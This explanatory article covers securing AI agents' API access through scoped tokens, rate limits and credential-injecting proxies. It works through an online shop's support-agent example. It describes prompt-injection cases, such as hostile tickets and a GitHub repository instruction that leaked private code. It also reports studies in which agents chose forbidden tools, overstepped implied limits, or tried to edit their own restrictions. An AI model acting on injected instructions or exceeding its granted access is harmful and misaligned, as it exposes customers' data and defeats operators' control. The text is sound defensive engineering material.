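# Designing API access for AI agents: scoped keys, rate limits, and proxies for reads and writes

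## What happens when an AI agent calls an API, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which actions to take. Many of those actions happen on other people's computers. For example, the agent may look up an order, file a bug report or send a message by calling an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another, usually over the web. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and the provider is the organisation that runs the API. To use the API, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves the caller is allowed access. This is often an API key, a long-lived secret string that gives access to anyone who holds it.

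Designing API access for agents means deciding what the credential should allow, where it should be kept, which requests should go through and how fast. Parts of this problem are older than AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in which 99.8% of the workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents also tend to get more permissions than they need, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes fine-grained permission control for them as still uncommon. Most excess permissions go unused in ordinary software, but they are much more likely to be used when an agent holds them.

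### A shop with 20 support agents

Suppose an online shop (the operator) runs 20 agents to answer support tickets. A software company (the provider) hosts the shop's customer database, and the agents access the records through the provider's API. The database holds records for 50,000 customers, and the API returns lists of them in pages of 100. The provider allows the shop 600 requests a minute. The agents share this rate limit with the shop's human staff, whose screens call the same API all day.

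Each agent works on one ticket at a time. For ticket 4711, from customer 812, these are the requests that matter:

| What the agent asks for | Request | Part of the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ticket | `GET /tickets/4711` | Yes |
| That customer's orders | `GET /customers/812/orders` | Yes |
| To post a reply | `POST /tickets/4711/replies` | Yes |
| Payment data | `GET /customers/812/payments` | No |
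| A list of customers | `GET /customers?page=1` | No |

Anything else the API offers, such as deleting a customer, is outside the job as well.

### One request from start to finish

Customer 812 has sent a ticket asking where a parcel is, and the agent has to look up the customer's orders. The agent's model only produces output and has no network connection of its own, so the operator gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. These tools are often wrappers around existing web APIs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the tool name `get_orders` with the customer number 812.

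Ordinary code then handles the model's request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". For most tools, the operator's software reads the tool's name and inputs, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either asks for another tool or finishes. It can ask for several tools at once. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same division of labour. Before a request leaves the operator's machine, the operator can therefore apply checks that don't depend on the model's good behaviour.

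The operator's code now builds a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web, whose current standard the RFC Editor (2022) announced under the title *HTTP Semantics*. When the agent later posts its reply to the customer, the request looks roughly like this:

```
POST /tickets/4711/replies
Authorization: Bearer shop-key-9f3c...

{"text": "Your parcel left our warehouse on Tuesday."}
```

The first word is the method, which gives the kind of operation. GET fetches data, POST usually submits or creates something, and DELETE removes it. The path follows the method and names the thing to act on. The `Authorization` line carries the credential, and the text in braces is the body, the content the agent is sending. A call that only fetches data is a read, and one that creates, changes or deletes something is a write.

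When a request arrives, the provider looks up the key to find out whose it is (authentication) and whether it permits this action (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail in different ways: an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request. A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it allows. The provider also counts the request against the rate limit. If everything is in order, the provider returns the data with status code 200. It returns a 401 if the key is missing or false, a 403 if the key is valid but its scope is too small, and a 429 if the caller is over its limit.

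The provider cannot check whether a request belongs to the agent's task. Suppose all 20 agents share one of the shop's keys, which has permission to read orders. The provider will then accept a request for customer 813's orders as valid, just as it would one for customer 812's, even though only customer 812 wrote the ticket. It cannot tell the two requests apart because only the shop knows which agent is working on which ticket.

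A provider may issue a permanent key or a short-lived token that expires after seconds, minutes or hours. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a range from static credentials that persist through an agent's sessions to tokens that expire automatically and so leave a thief less time to use them.

Many agents call APIs through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. When a tool wraps an API, the agent sends its call to the MCP server offering that tool, and the server makes the API request. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardised how the server should authenticate to the API, so this step often relied on custom code.

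MCP also complicates the division by method. Every tool call that reaches an MCP server over the web is sent as a POST, even if it only reads data, like the sample search for "otters" in the July release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Sorting by method alone would therefore classify all these calls as writes. The new version does require each such request to carry the tool's name in a header, one of the labelled lines above the body, so that software along the route can act on it without parsing the body.

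### How agents differ from other API clients

South rightly treats an agent that calls a service as a client application, subject to the same principles of authentication and authorization as any other. Hartman (2026), in the Internet-Draft *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (a working document, not a standard), describes how agents differ from conventional services. Agents decide which APIs to call, while conventional services follow fixed patterns. Attackers can reach agents through their prompts and tools. The permissions they need change from task to task, and agents act for users who are not present at each step.

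An agent's permissions are hard to set in advance because a model chooses its API calls while it runs. By contrast, a developer can read the source code of an ordinary order-tracking program and list every request it could send. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and leaves the question open for public comment.

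The question is fairly easy to answer for the support agents, since three kinds of request cover the job. It is harder for a general-purpose assistant. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic access token of broad scope. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (project folder) that the user can access. If the user only wants a summary of one repository's open issues, two tools that can read that repository are enough. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Models also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that would work. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

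An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document, message or web page that makes the agent follow their instructions instead of its operator's. The shop is vulnerable because any customer can write a ticket. A customer might write that, for quality control, the agent must fetch the customer list and paste it into the reply. The model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as its real instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read but which is also a source of hostile instructions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent, using a valid credential at every step, to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

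The number and speed of agents' requests can also cause problems. Booth and colleagues forecast that the scale and range of actions could grow exponentially with agents. Some of the growth is already measurable. In the MCP release post, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, whose customers query monitoring data about their software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. The same post reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. An agent can send its next request as soon as it receives a response, and 20 agents with the same model and instructions can all make the same mistake in the same minute.

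Badly written scripts have flooded APIs for decades, and a stolen key does the same damage whoever lost it. The difference in speed between agents and scripts is mostly one of degree. Agents add a different risk because the text they read can change what they do. An ordinary order-tracking program that works as designed does not start listing customers because a customer asked it to in a complaint about a parcel, but an agent might.

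### What can go wrong in the shop

Kaithapuram (2026), in *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One*, warns that agents with valid credentials can overwhelm APIs, duplicate requests and reach data they don't need. In the shop, the last danger takes the form of restricted reads, where an agent requests payment data or starts paging through the customers, either because a ticket contained instructions to do so or because the model judged that a full list would help. At 100 customers per request, the whole list of 50,000 takes 500 requests, which an agent can make in 50 seconds at 600 requests a minute. If the staff and the other agents are making few requests, the agent can do this without reaching the provider's limit.

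Unwanted writes include deleting a customer record and performing the same action twice. If an agent posts a reply and the connection drops after the provider stores it but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may try again and send the customer the same message twice. A duplicate reply does little harm, but a duplicate refund would matter. Stolen data can also get out through writes. An agent that is allowed to both read records and post replies can be made to copy records into a reply, much as the GitHub agent copied private code to a public place.

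Leaked credentials are worse than any single bad request because the damage continues outside the agent. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual leak in five stages. They work for Corvic, which sells a product to prevent such leaks, but the stages are easy to check. In the shop's case, a developer pastes the API key into the agent's instructions, which the software copies into conversation histories and logs. A hostile ticket asks the agent to repeat its configuration, and the agent includes the key in its reply. The key's scope is broad, so it gives access to the whole database. Because the key doesn't expire, the attacker can keep using it from another computer, where none of the shop's controls on the agent apply. Attackers can also steal keys without going through the model. Hartman cites a March 2026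 attack that planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM, a program that thousands of companies use to route requests to AI models and that holds their keys to those models.

An agent can overload an API without an attacker being involved. A normal ticket takes three requests. Even at the fast pace of one ticket a minute each, 20 agents would make only 60 requests a minute, a tenth of the provider's limit. But a single agent stuck in a loop, retrying a failed call ten times a second, makes 600 requests a minute. The provider then rejects many requests from the other agents and the human staff with a 429 error.

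### Four means of control

Most of the remedies involve a proxy, a program that receives the agent's requests before they reach the API and can change or refuse them. The shop can use it in four ways.

- **Hold the key elsewhere.** The proxy keeps the real key and adds it to each request after the request has left the agent, a technique known as credential injection. A hostile ticket then cannot extract the key, because the agent never had it. Kenney and colleagues are clear that this is not sufficient: an agent that holds no secret can still call a destructive operation that the key permits.
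- **Narrow the key.** Instead of one permanent key to everything, each agent works under a short-lived token whose scope covers, ideally, one ticket and one customer.
- **Check each request.** The proxy compares every call with a policy, the written rules by which it allows, refuses or holds a request. For the support agents the policy can be an allowlist, which permits the three requests in the job and refuses everything else.
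- **Limit the rate.** The proxy gives each agent its own cap, for instance with a token bucket, a store of request units that refills at a fixed rate, so that one looping agent cannot spend the whole shop's 600.

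## Is it enough to tell the agent what it may not do?

A simpler step than setting up a proxy is to add a few lines to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes before any ticket arrives. The new lines could tell the agent to read only its own ticket and that customer's orders, post one reply and never open payment data. This costs almost nothing, needs no new software and takes effect with the next ticket. Plain language can also express rules that are awkward to write as code, such as not telling a customer more about an order than they asked.

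Recent models can follow such rules very well when nobody is trying to make them break the rules. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 14 office jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds, to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each job contained one item that the agent could not complete within the rules, along with a forbidden tool that would have completed it. In 840 runs, neither version ever used the forbidden tool. This is a good result for a method that takes almost no effort, but it is not a guarantee. Each group of runs was small enough that a true rate of 3.5% to 5.2% would still be compatible with the result, and nobody was attacking the agents.

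### Uppala's experiment

In the shop, however, any customer can write a ticket that pressures the agent to break its rules. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested instructions under that kind of pressure and compared them with a proxy. The experiment used 507 tools in MCP format, covering real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool was labeled with a domain, such as payments, messaging or analytics, and each agent had permission to use tools from only one domain.

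Uppala then wrote 200 tasks by hand in which the most suitable tool was forbidden, 50 for each of four kinds of pressure. A direct task named the forbidden operation, for example by telling an agent that handles customer records to charge a client's card. An indirect task only implied it. In a role escalation task, the requester claimed a rank or an approval that would override the rules. A multi-step task began with something harmless, such as merging a code fix, then moved to something forbidden, such as testing the fix by charging an account.

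For each task, a model had to pick a tool under three conditions. In the first, it saw all the tools from the permitted and the forbidden domain, between 71 and 182 of them, with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but the system prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade all others, however the task was framed. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, and checked each call again. The models chose a forbidden tool in these shares of the tasks:

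| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

In Uppala's paper, models without guidance chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of tasks. The abstract mistakenly gives that range for models that were told not to use them.

Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. In one task, the writer claimed to be the chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. Haiku picked `stripe_create_refund`. The proxy hides that tool from analytics agents. Qwen did worst on the indirect tasks, where the allowlist didn't help. It chose a forbidden tool in 58% of them with the allowlist and in 52% without.

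Uppala also ran 140 harmless requests to check whether the controls got in the way of good calls, this time letting the models call no tool if they preferred. Llama completed 73.6% of them without guidance, 77.9% with the allowlist and 82.1% behind the proxy. Qwen completed 59.3%, 60.7% and 48.6%, and Haiku 16.4%, 19.3% and 18.6%. The shorter list seems to have helped Llama and hurt Qwen, while Haiku scored too low in every condition to support much of a conclusion. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call. Its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to answer.

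### How far to trust these numbers

The proxy would have scored 0% with any model and any set of tasks, because a model that picks from a list cannot pick a tool that isn't on it. Uppala acknowledges this. Only the allowlist numbers are informative, but they also have problems.

The main experiment forced the model to pick a tool, so it couldn't decline or ask a question. A permitted tool was always available, but it was a poor fit for the task. In a side experiment, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and didn't require them to call one. With the allowlist in its prompt, Haiku called no tool on 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% in the main experiment might therefore have been much lower if it had been free to refuse.

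The models are also small or old by December 2026, and Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist. The measured delay comes from a single machine and covers only listing tools. A proxy elsewhere on the network adds a second hop to every call.

### What stronger models do

Measurements on the frontier models of 2026 agree with Uppala's, though the failure rates are often lower when the prompt states the rule clearly. In the closest counterpart, *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 against rules such as a $500 limit on transfers, using requests designed to make it break them. The model made a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes when it wasn't told the rules and in 13% to 15% when the prompt contained them. But the same prompt also made it refuse about 9% of harmless requests.

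A 13% failure rate is worse than it sounds because an attacker can try again. If each hostile ticket had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Even at Llama's 4%, the chance would be about 87% with fifty tickets. Real attempts aren't independent, but a customer can reword a ticket and submit it again.

The wording of a prohibition also matters, in ways that are hard to plan for. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied agents that can edit their own settings, including six that limit what the agent may do or who may reach it. With no protection, gpt-5.6-luna saved a forbidden change on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. A prompt that named the six settings stopped every request that also named them, but did not help with requests that only described a goal, such as reaching the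 agent from a laptop on the same wifi (10 of 36 led to a forbidden change, against 8 of 36 with no prompt). A prompt that described the forbidden effects did the reverse. Both prompts together still let 4 of 36 through.

Hossain and Mahmud also put a check into the tool that saves the settings. The models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases, and the check blocked all of them. The code guarantees this result too, but the attempts show that the check had something to stop. The experiment is small (18 requests, repeated several times), and the main result on wording comes from one frontier model.

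*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports the best result for instructions under attack. Leong planted forged orders in agents' stored notes, telling them to delete files. When the system prompt granted only read access and prohibited deletion, 15 models called the delete tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. When the prompt didn't prohibit deletion, one fixed attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials on the vulnerable models. The two tests used different attack texts, so the system prompt explains only part of the gap.

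*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) likewise found that a safety paragraph in the prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models tested but did not eliminate them in any. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the paragraph and 31% without it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still requested four production secrets, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access controls in that run blocked the requests.

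Agents overstep more when their limits are mostly implied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks where only the user's request set the limits. The agents exceeded those limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made no difference overall. They overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%). Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, ran a stress test with tempting shortcuts and no attacker. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, more than the weaker models, which also completed fewer tasks. Neither experiment tests an explicit allowlist, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

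*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of prompted agents with and without outside enforcement. The team works for Redpanda, which has a proxy of this kind in production, so they have an interest in the result. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In a benchmark of 3,621 trials with four models, the proxy cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost tasks had depended on forbidden data or actions, and the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

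### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

An MCP proxy can act on the `tools/list` request that an agent's software sends before the agent can use any tools, and on the separate `tools/call` request it sends for each use. Uppala's proxy acts on both. When it receives a list request, it reads the agent's role from a signed token, looks up which domains that role may use, and returns only the tools labeled with those domains. When a call arrives, it checks the tool's label against the role again before passing the call on.

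Hiding forbidden tools at discovery removes the listing that might lead an agent to try them. It also saves space. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (here, the fragments of text that a model reads) to every request. A shorter list may also make attacks less likely to succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared proxies that show an agent every tool at once with proxies that let it look tools up as needed. Even with GPT-5.4, the stronger of two models, attacks hidden in tools or data succeeded less often when the agent looked tools up, almost entirely because malicious tools planted in the list did less damage. The experiment varied how many tools the agent saw, but not what it had permission to do.

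But anyone who knows a hidden tool's name can still try to call it. The model might guess `delete_customer` from the names of the other tools, or a hostile ticket might supply it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (May 2026) described this flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, a program through which agents manage clusters of servers. Operators could restrict agents to read-only tools, but the program only hid the forbidden tools from the list, so any client that knew their names could still run them. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 3.6.0.

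A filter can also run too early. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, a personal agent, could add bundled tools to its list after the filter had finished, so tools the operator had forbidden stayed available. A check at call time catches both mistakes if every call must pass through it. An agent that holds the real API key can bypass the proxy, which is one reason not to give it the key.

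The check at call time also has to cover more than the tool's name. Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test set used a permitted tool with a forbidden amount or record, or in forbidden circumstances, so hiding tools would have prevented none of them. In the shop, the agent may call `get_orders`, but for ticket 4711 it may only do so with customer number 812. The proxy can enforce that if it has the number of the ticket the agent is working on.

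Some misuse will get past such a check. In Leong's sandbox, an outside monitor stopped all 83 attempts to delete files beyond a credential's scope, but 31 of the 42 trials in which Leong tried to induce a deletion within the scope ended in one. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that private data can also leave inside the text of a permitted call, and that checks on individual calls cannot detect this.

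### What instructions are still good for

Enforcement stops forbidden calls from taking effect, but it doesn't stop the model from attempting them. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in attempts when they switched blocking on, whereas the safety paragraph did reduce them. Each blocked attempt wastes a step, so it is more efficient to tell the agent its limits at the start. In *AgentLTL* (2026), most models made more calls in total when a system blocked bad calls and warned the agent, about six more per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma-4-26B.

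The list should contain exactly the tools the request needs. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tools seven models called for each tool that a request strictly needed. Without guidance, the models' averages ranged from 1.2 to 2.4. With a list of exactly the needed tools, the average fell to just under 1, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list included tools the request didn't need, the models called those too, roughly in proportion to their number. A general assistant has no such list, but the shop does, and it can generate both the prompt and the proxy's policy from the same file so that they stay consistent.

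An agent can also receive instructions when a call is refused. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repeated fewer blocked calls when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, and four of the five models tested completed more tasks than with a bare refusal. Millstone and colleagues' proxy returns only an unexplained failure, because error messages can also leak information. I expect most operators to need both explained and unexplained refusals, but the shop's proxy can include explanations because its three permitted requests are not secret.

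Finally, the prompt can tell the agent what to do when its permissions aren't enough. In the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), although the consulting may not be the cause. In the shop, no user is waiting to answer questions, but the agent can pass a ticket that needs payment data to a member of staff.

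## How can an agent use a key it never holds?

An agent that holds the real API key can bypass the proxy's checks, so the key has to stay out of the agent's environment, including the files, settings and programs on the machine where it runs. The proxy adds the key to each approved request after the request leaves the agent.

Anthropic adopted this design after first running its hosted agents in the same container (an isolated software environment) as their credentials, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. Code that Claude wrote ran there too, so a prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to expose them. Anyone who obtained the tokens could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' scope, but that depends on guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and such guesses go out of date as models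 improve. Instead, it put the tokens where the code couldn't reach them. Claude now calls MCP tools through a proxy, which takes a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault (a protected store for secrets) and makes the call.

Keeping the key out of an agent's reach matters more when the agent can run its own code, because that code can read any credential in its environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a vault doesn't help if the operator then copies the secret into that environment. The shop's support agents can only use the tools the shop gave them, so the shop's own code could hold the key without showing it to the model. Even for these agents, though, a proxy gives the shop one place to tell 20 agents apart and check what each of them requests.

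### One reply to a customer

Suppose the agent has found the parcel for ticket 4711 and is ready to answer. Its settings contain a placeholder, which is a dummy string where the key would normally be, and a token that identifies the agent to the proxy. The request it sends looks roughly like this:

```
POST /tickets/4711/replies
Host: api.shopdata.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-0000
Proxy-Authorization: agent-07-token...

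{"text": "Your parcel left our warehouse on Tuesday."}
```

The proxy authenticates the agent before doing anything else. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* describes a system that returns a 407 error if a request has no token and a 403 if the token is invalid, expired or revoked. In the shop, the token identifies the sender as agent 7, which is working on ticket 4711.

Next, the proxy compares the host, method and path with its policy. Agent 7 may post replies to ticket 4711 at this host, so the request passes. The proxy would reject a request for the customer list at this step, before accessing the key.

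The proxy then looks up the shop's real key. It can keep a copy in memory instead of fetching it from the vault every time. Infisical's proxy refreshes its copies every 60 seconds, so the operator can replace a key without restarting any agents.

There are two common ways to add the key. The proxy can overwrite the whole `Authorization` line, whatever the agent put there, as Infisical does with its header rewrites. Or it can search for the placeholder and replace only that. A placeholder is useful even with the first method, since many programs refuse to start without something that looks like a key. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation of a tool for managing secrets, shows one for the payment company Stripe that consists of the usual prefix `sk_test_` and a row of zeros. After the swap, the shop's request carries the real key:

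```
Authorization: Bearer shop-key-9f3c...
```

The proxy removes the agent's own token and forwards the request. It then searches the provider's response for the key, because some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this step for user-defined secrets. The proxy masks the key, in its original form or any of three common encodings, before the response reaches the agent. It can still miss a key that a service has split across several fields. Varlock's proxy scans only small, uncompressed text responses. Filtering is therefore a backup, and the operator should mainly rely on sending the key only to services that don't send it back.

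Filtering for the key also misses any new credential the provider issues in exchange for it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a proxy that replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. If a program in the agent's environment uses the stored secret to obtain a session token, the token arrives there in full. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

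Finally, the proxy logs the call. The shop needs this log because the provider's records show only the shared key, not which agent made the request. Infisical lets the proxy, but not the agent, report when a credential was last used, because a compromised agent could forge these reports.

The agent still holds one credential, its token for the proxy. Infisical's version of that token only lets its holder send traffic through the proxy to services the agent could already use, and it can't fetch a secret. The operator should also keep the proxy on a private network, so that a thief who copies the token to another computer can't reach the proxy.

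### Changing a request inside an encrypted connection

To do all this, the proxy has to read and edit the agent's requests, but TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, is designed to prevent anyone between the agent and the API from doing that. An ordinary proxy handles HTTPS by opening a tunnel. The agent's software requests a connection to `api.shopdata.example`, then negotiates encryption with the API through the tunnel. The proxy can see the hostname but not the path, headers or body, so it can't add a key.

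A proxy that injects credentials has to end the encrypted connection from the agent. A program normally accepts a server's certificate if it names the right host and an authority on the program's trust list has signed it. The operator creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the trust list on the agent's machine. When the agent calls the API, the proxy issues a certificate for `api.shopdata.example` on the spot and answers under that name. It decrypts the request, checks it and inserts the key. Then it opens a second TLS connection to the real API, whose certificate it verifies in the usual way. Both connections are encrypted, so between the agent and the API, the request is readable only inside the proxy.

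This approach has drawbacks. The operator has to make each program on the agent's machine trust the proxy's certificate authority, and programs look for their trust lists in different places. Infisical's launcher sets six environment variables for this purpose, and a program that reads none of them will reject the proxy's certificates. The proxy can also read everything in the traffic, including customers' names and orders, so its memory and logs need as much protection as the database.

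The authority's signing key needs even more care, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the agent's machine. Infisical limits this risk by always keeping the root key on its server and giving the proxy an intermediate certificate that lasts seven days and can't create further authorities. The proxy uses this certificate to issue 24-hour certificates for individual hosts.

Interception also breaks some kinds of traffic. Varlock's proxy supports only HTTP/1.1 on the hosts where it injects keys, which rules out gRPC and WebSockets, two common ways for programs to exchange a stream of messages. Amazon's cloud services cause a different problem because their clients use the secret to sign each request instead of sending it, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. The proxy can solve this by signing the request itself. *Credentials & Connections*, by the access-control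 company Permit.io, describes a proxy that obtains temporary Amazon credentials, which last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, and signs each request after it has left the agent.

### Where to put the proxy

An operator can avoid TLS interception by having the agent's tools call the proxy's address instead of the API's. The proxy is then the server that the agent means to reach, so it can read the request without impersonating anyone. There are three common arrangements:

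| Placement | How requests reach the proxy | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward proxy | A setting such as `HTTPS_PROXY` sends the agent's web traffic through it | Covers many APIs without changes to the agent's code | Needs TLS interception, and some programs ignore the setting |
| Sidecar | The agent calls a local address, where a helper container beside it is listening | A fault or overload affects one agent | The operator runs one proxy per agent, each with its own copy of the keys |
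| Gateway address | The agent's tools call the proxy's address in place of the API's | No TLS interception | The operator has to configure each API separately |

These can be combined, since "sidecar" describes where the proxy runs and the other two describe how requests reach it. For example, a sidecar can act as a gateway at a local address.

A forward proxy suits a coding agent that might call dozens of services. Anthropic documents the gateway approach for calls to its own models, where one setting changes the address that Claude Code uses. For other services, it suggests either a forward proxy that intercepts TLS or a custom tool that passes requests to a program outside the agent's environment. A gateway suits the shop, which wrote its own tools and calls a single API, because a developer only has to change the address in the code behind three tools.

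In an Internet-Draft comparing three models, Hartman rates the proxy's isolation as the strongest and notes that it works with any API. But Hartman also lists its weaknesses: each call takes two network hops, the agents stop working if the proxy fails, and a busy proxy can slow them all down. Hartman therefore prefers to give the agent a short-lived token where the provider can issue one, and to use the proxy otherwise.

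### Binding each key to its host

A proxy that injects keys needs a rule about where each key may go. Without one, a misled agent could send its placeholder to a stranger's server, and the proxy would deliver the real key there. The shop's proxy should therefore add the shop's key only to requests for `api.shopdata.example` and leave the placeholder unchanged in requests to any other host.

The major systems all support this. OpenAI's *Shell* describes hosted agents that see only a name such as `$API_KEY`, while a sidecar supplies the real value for approved domains. Anthropic's vaults let the operator list the allowed hosts for each secret. They also offer an "unrestricted" setting for programs whose destinations the operator can't list in advance. Anthropic warns that with this setting, only the network policy limits where the secret can go.

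Wildcards can undo the binding by accident. In Permit.io's proxy, `*` also matches dots, so the pattern `api.*` covers every host whose name begins with "api.". In Docker's local sandboxes, `*` matches a single part of a name and `**` matches any number of parts. Someone who copies a rule from Docker to Permit.io could therefore widen it without noticing. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, the cloud version accepts only exact host names, which prevents this mistake. An operator with only a few APIs can use exact host names in every product without losing anything.

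The binding should also specify which part of the request the proxy may put the key in. An API usually reads its key from a header, whereas an agent often assembles the body from whatever text it is working with. If the shop's proxy also replaced placeholders in the body, a hostile ticket could contain an instruction to include the placeholder in the reply, and the customer would receive the real key. Docker's proxy replaces placeholders only in headers, while Anthropic's replaces them in both headers and the body by default. The shop should choose the header-only setting, which Anthropic's documentation describes as narrower.

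A server can redirect a request to another address, so the proxy also has to check the new address before it sends the key again. dvergr, a small open-source agent project, lists this check as a future improvement, with the alternative of not following redirects for requests that carry a secret.

### Closing every other route

The second design requirement is that the agent's machine can reach only the proxy. Programs on the machine can ignore a setting such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, and Infisical states that nothing in its proxy forces traffic through it. The operator has to enforce the route with a firewall or an isolated network that the agent can't change.

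Blocking direct calls is useful even when the agent has no key to use on them. The provider would reject such a call with a 401 error, but an agent with an open connection could still send data it has already read to any server that accepts it, bypassing the proxy's checks, limits and logs. It could also use any other key left on the machine.

Docker's sandboxes come closest to meeting this requirement without extra setup. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, all outgoing TCP connections (the kind web traffic normally uses) pass through a proxy on the user's computer, which allows only destinations that match a rule. UDP, the main alternative to TCP, is off by default, and the sandbox's resolver applies the same policy to host name lookups. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends a private network with no internet gateway and firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except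 to the proxy.

The block must also hold if the proxy fails. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents in which rules separate from the proxy stop traffic if the proxy crashes. The agents lose their connection, but no request goes out unchecked.

Many products leave this protection off by default. Infisical's and Varlock's proxies forward requests to unknown hosts without adding a key. Agents in NanoClaw, a framework that runs each agent in its own container, have ordinary internet access until the operator turns on a lockdown. These defaults are practical because coding agents constantly read documentation and download packages from sites that need no key. But an operator who keeps them has hidden the keys without restricting where the agent can send data. The support agents don't need to browse, so the shop can block all unknown hosts from the first day.

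### Scattered keys in a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) shows what can happen without such a design. It describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, each running OpenClaw on its own virtual machine, with Claude as the model. On March 11, 2026, another agent scanned the machines' startup scripts, command histories and configuration files for exposed credentials.

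It reported four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines. One agent's startup script contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and the keys to its model service. Every user of that machine could also read the configuration file that held all of the agent's stored credentials. A second agent's configuration file was readable in the same way, and a third agent had a model key in its startup script. The keys had accumulated where it was convenient to put them, and nobody had to break anything to get at them.

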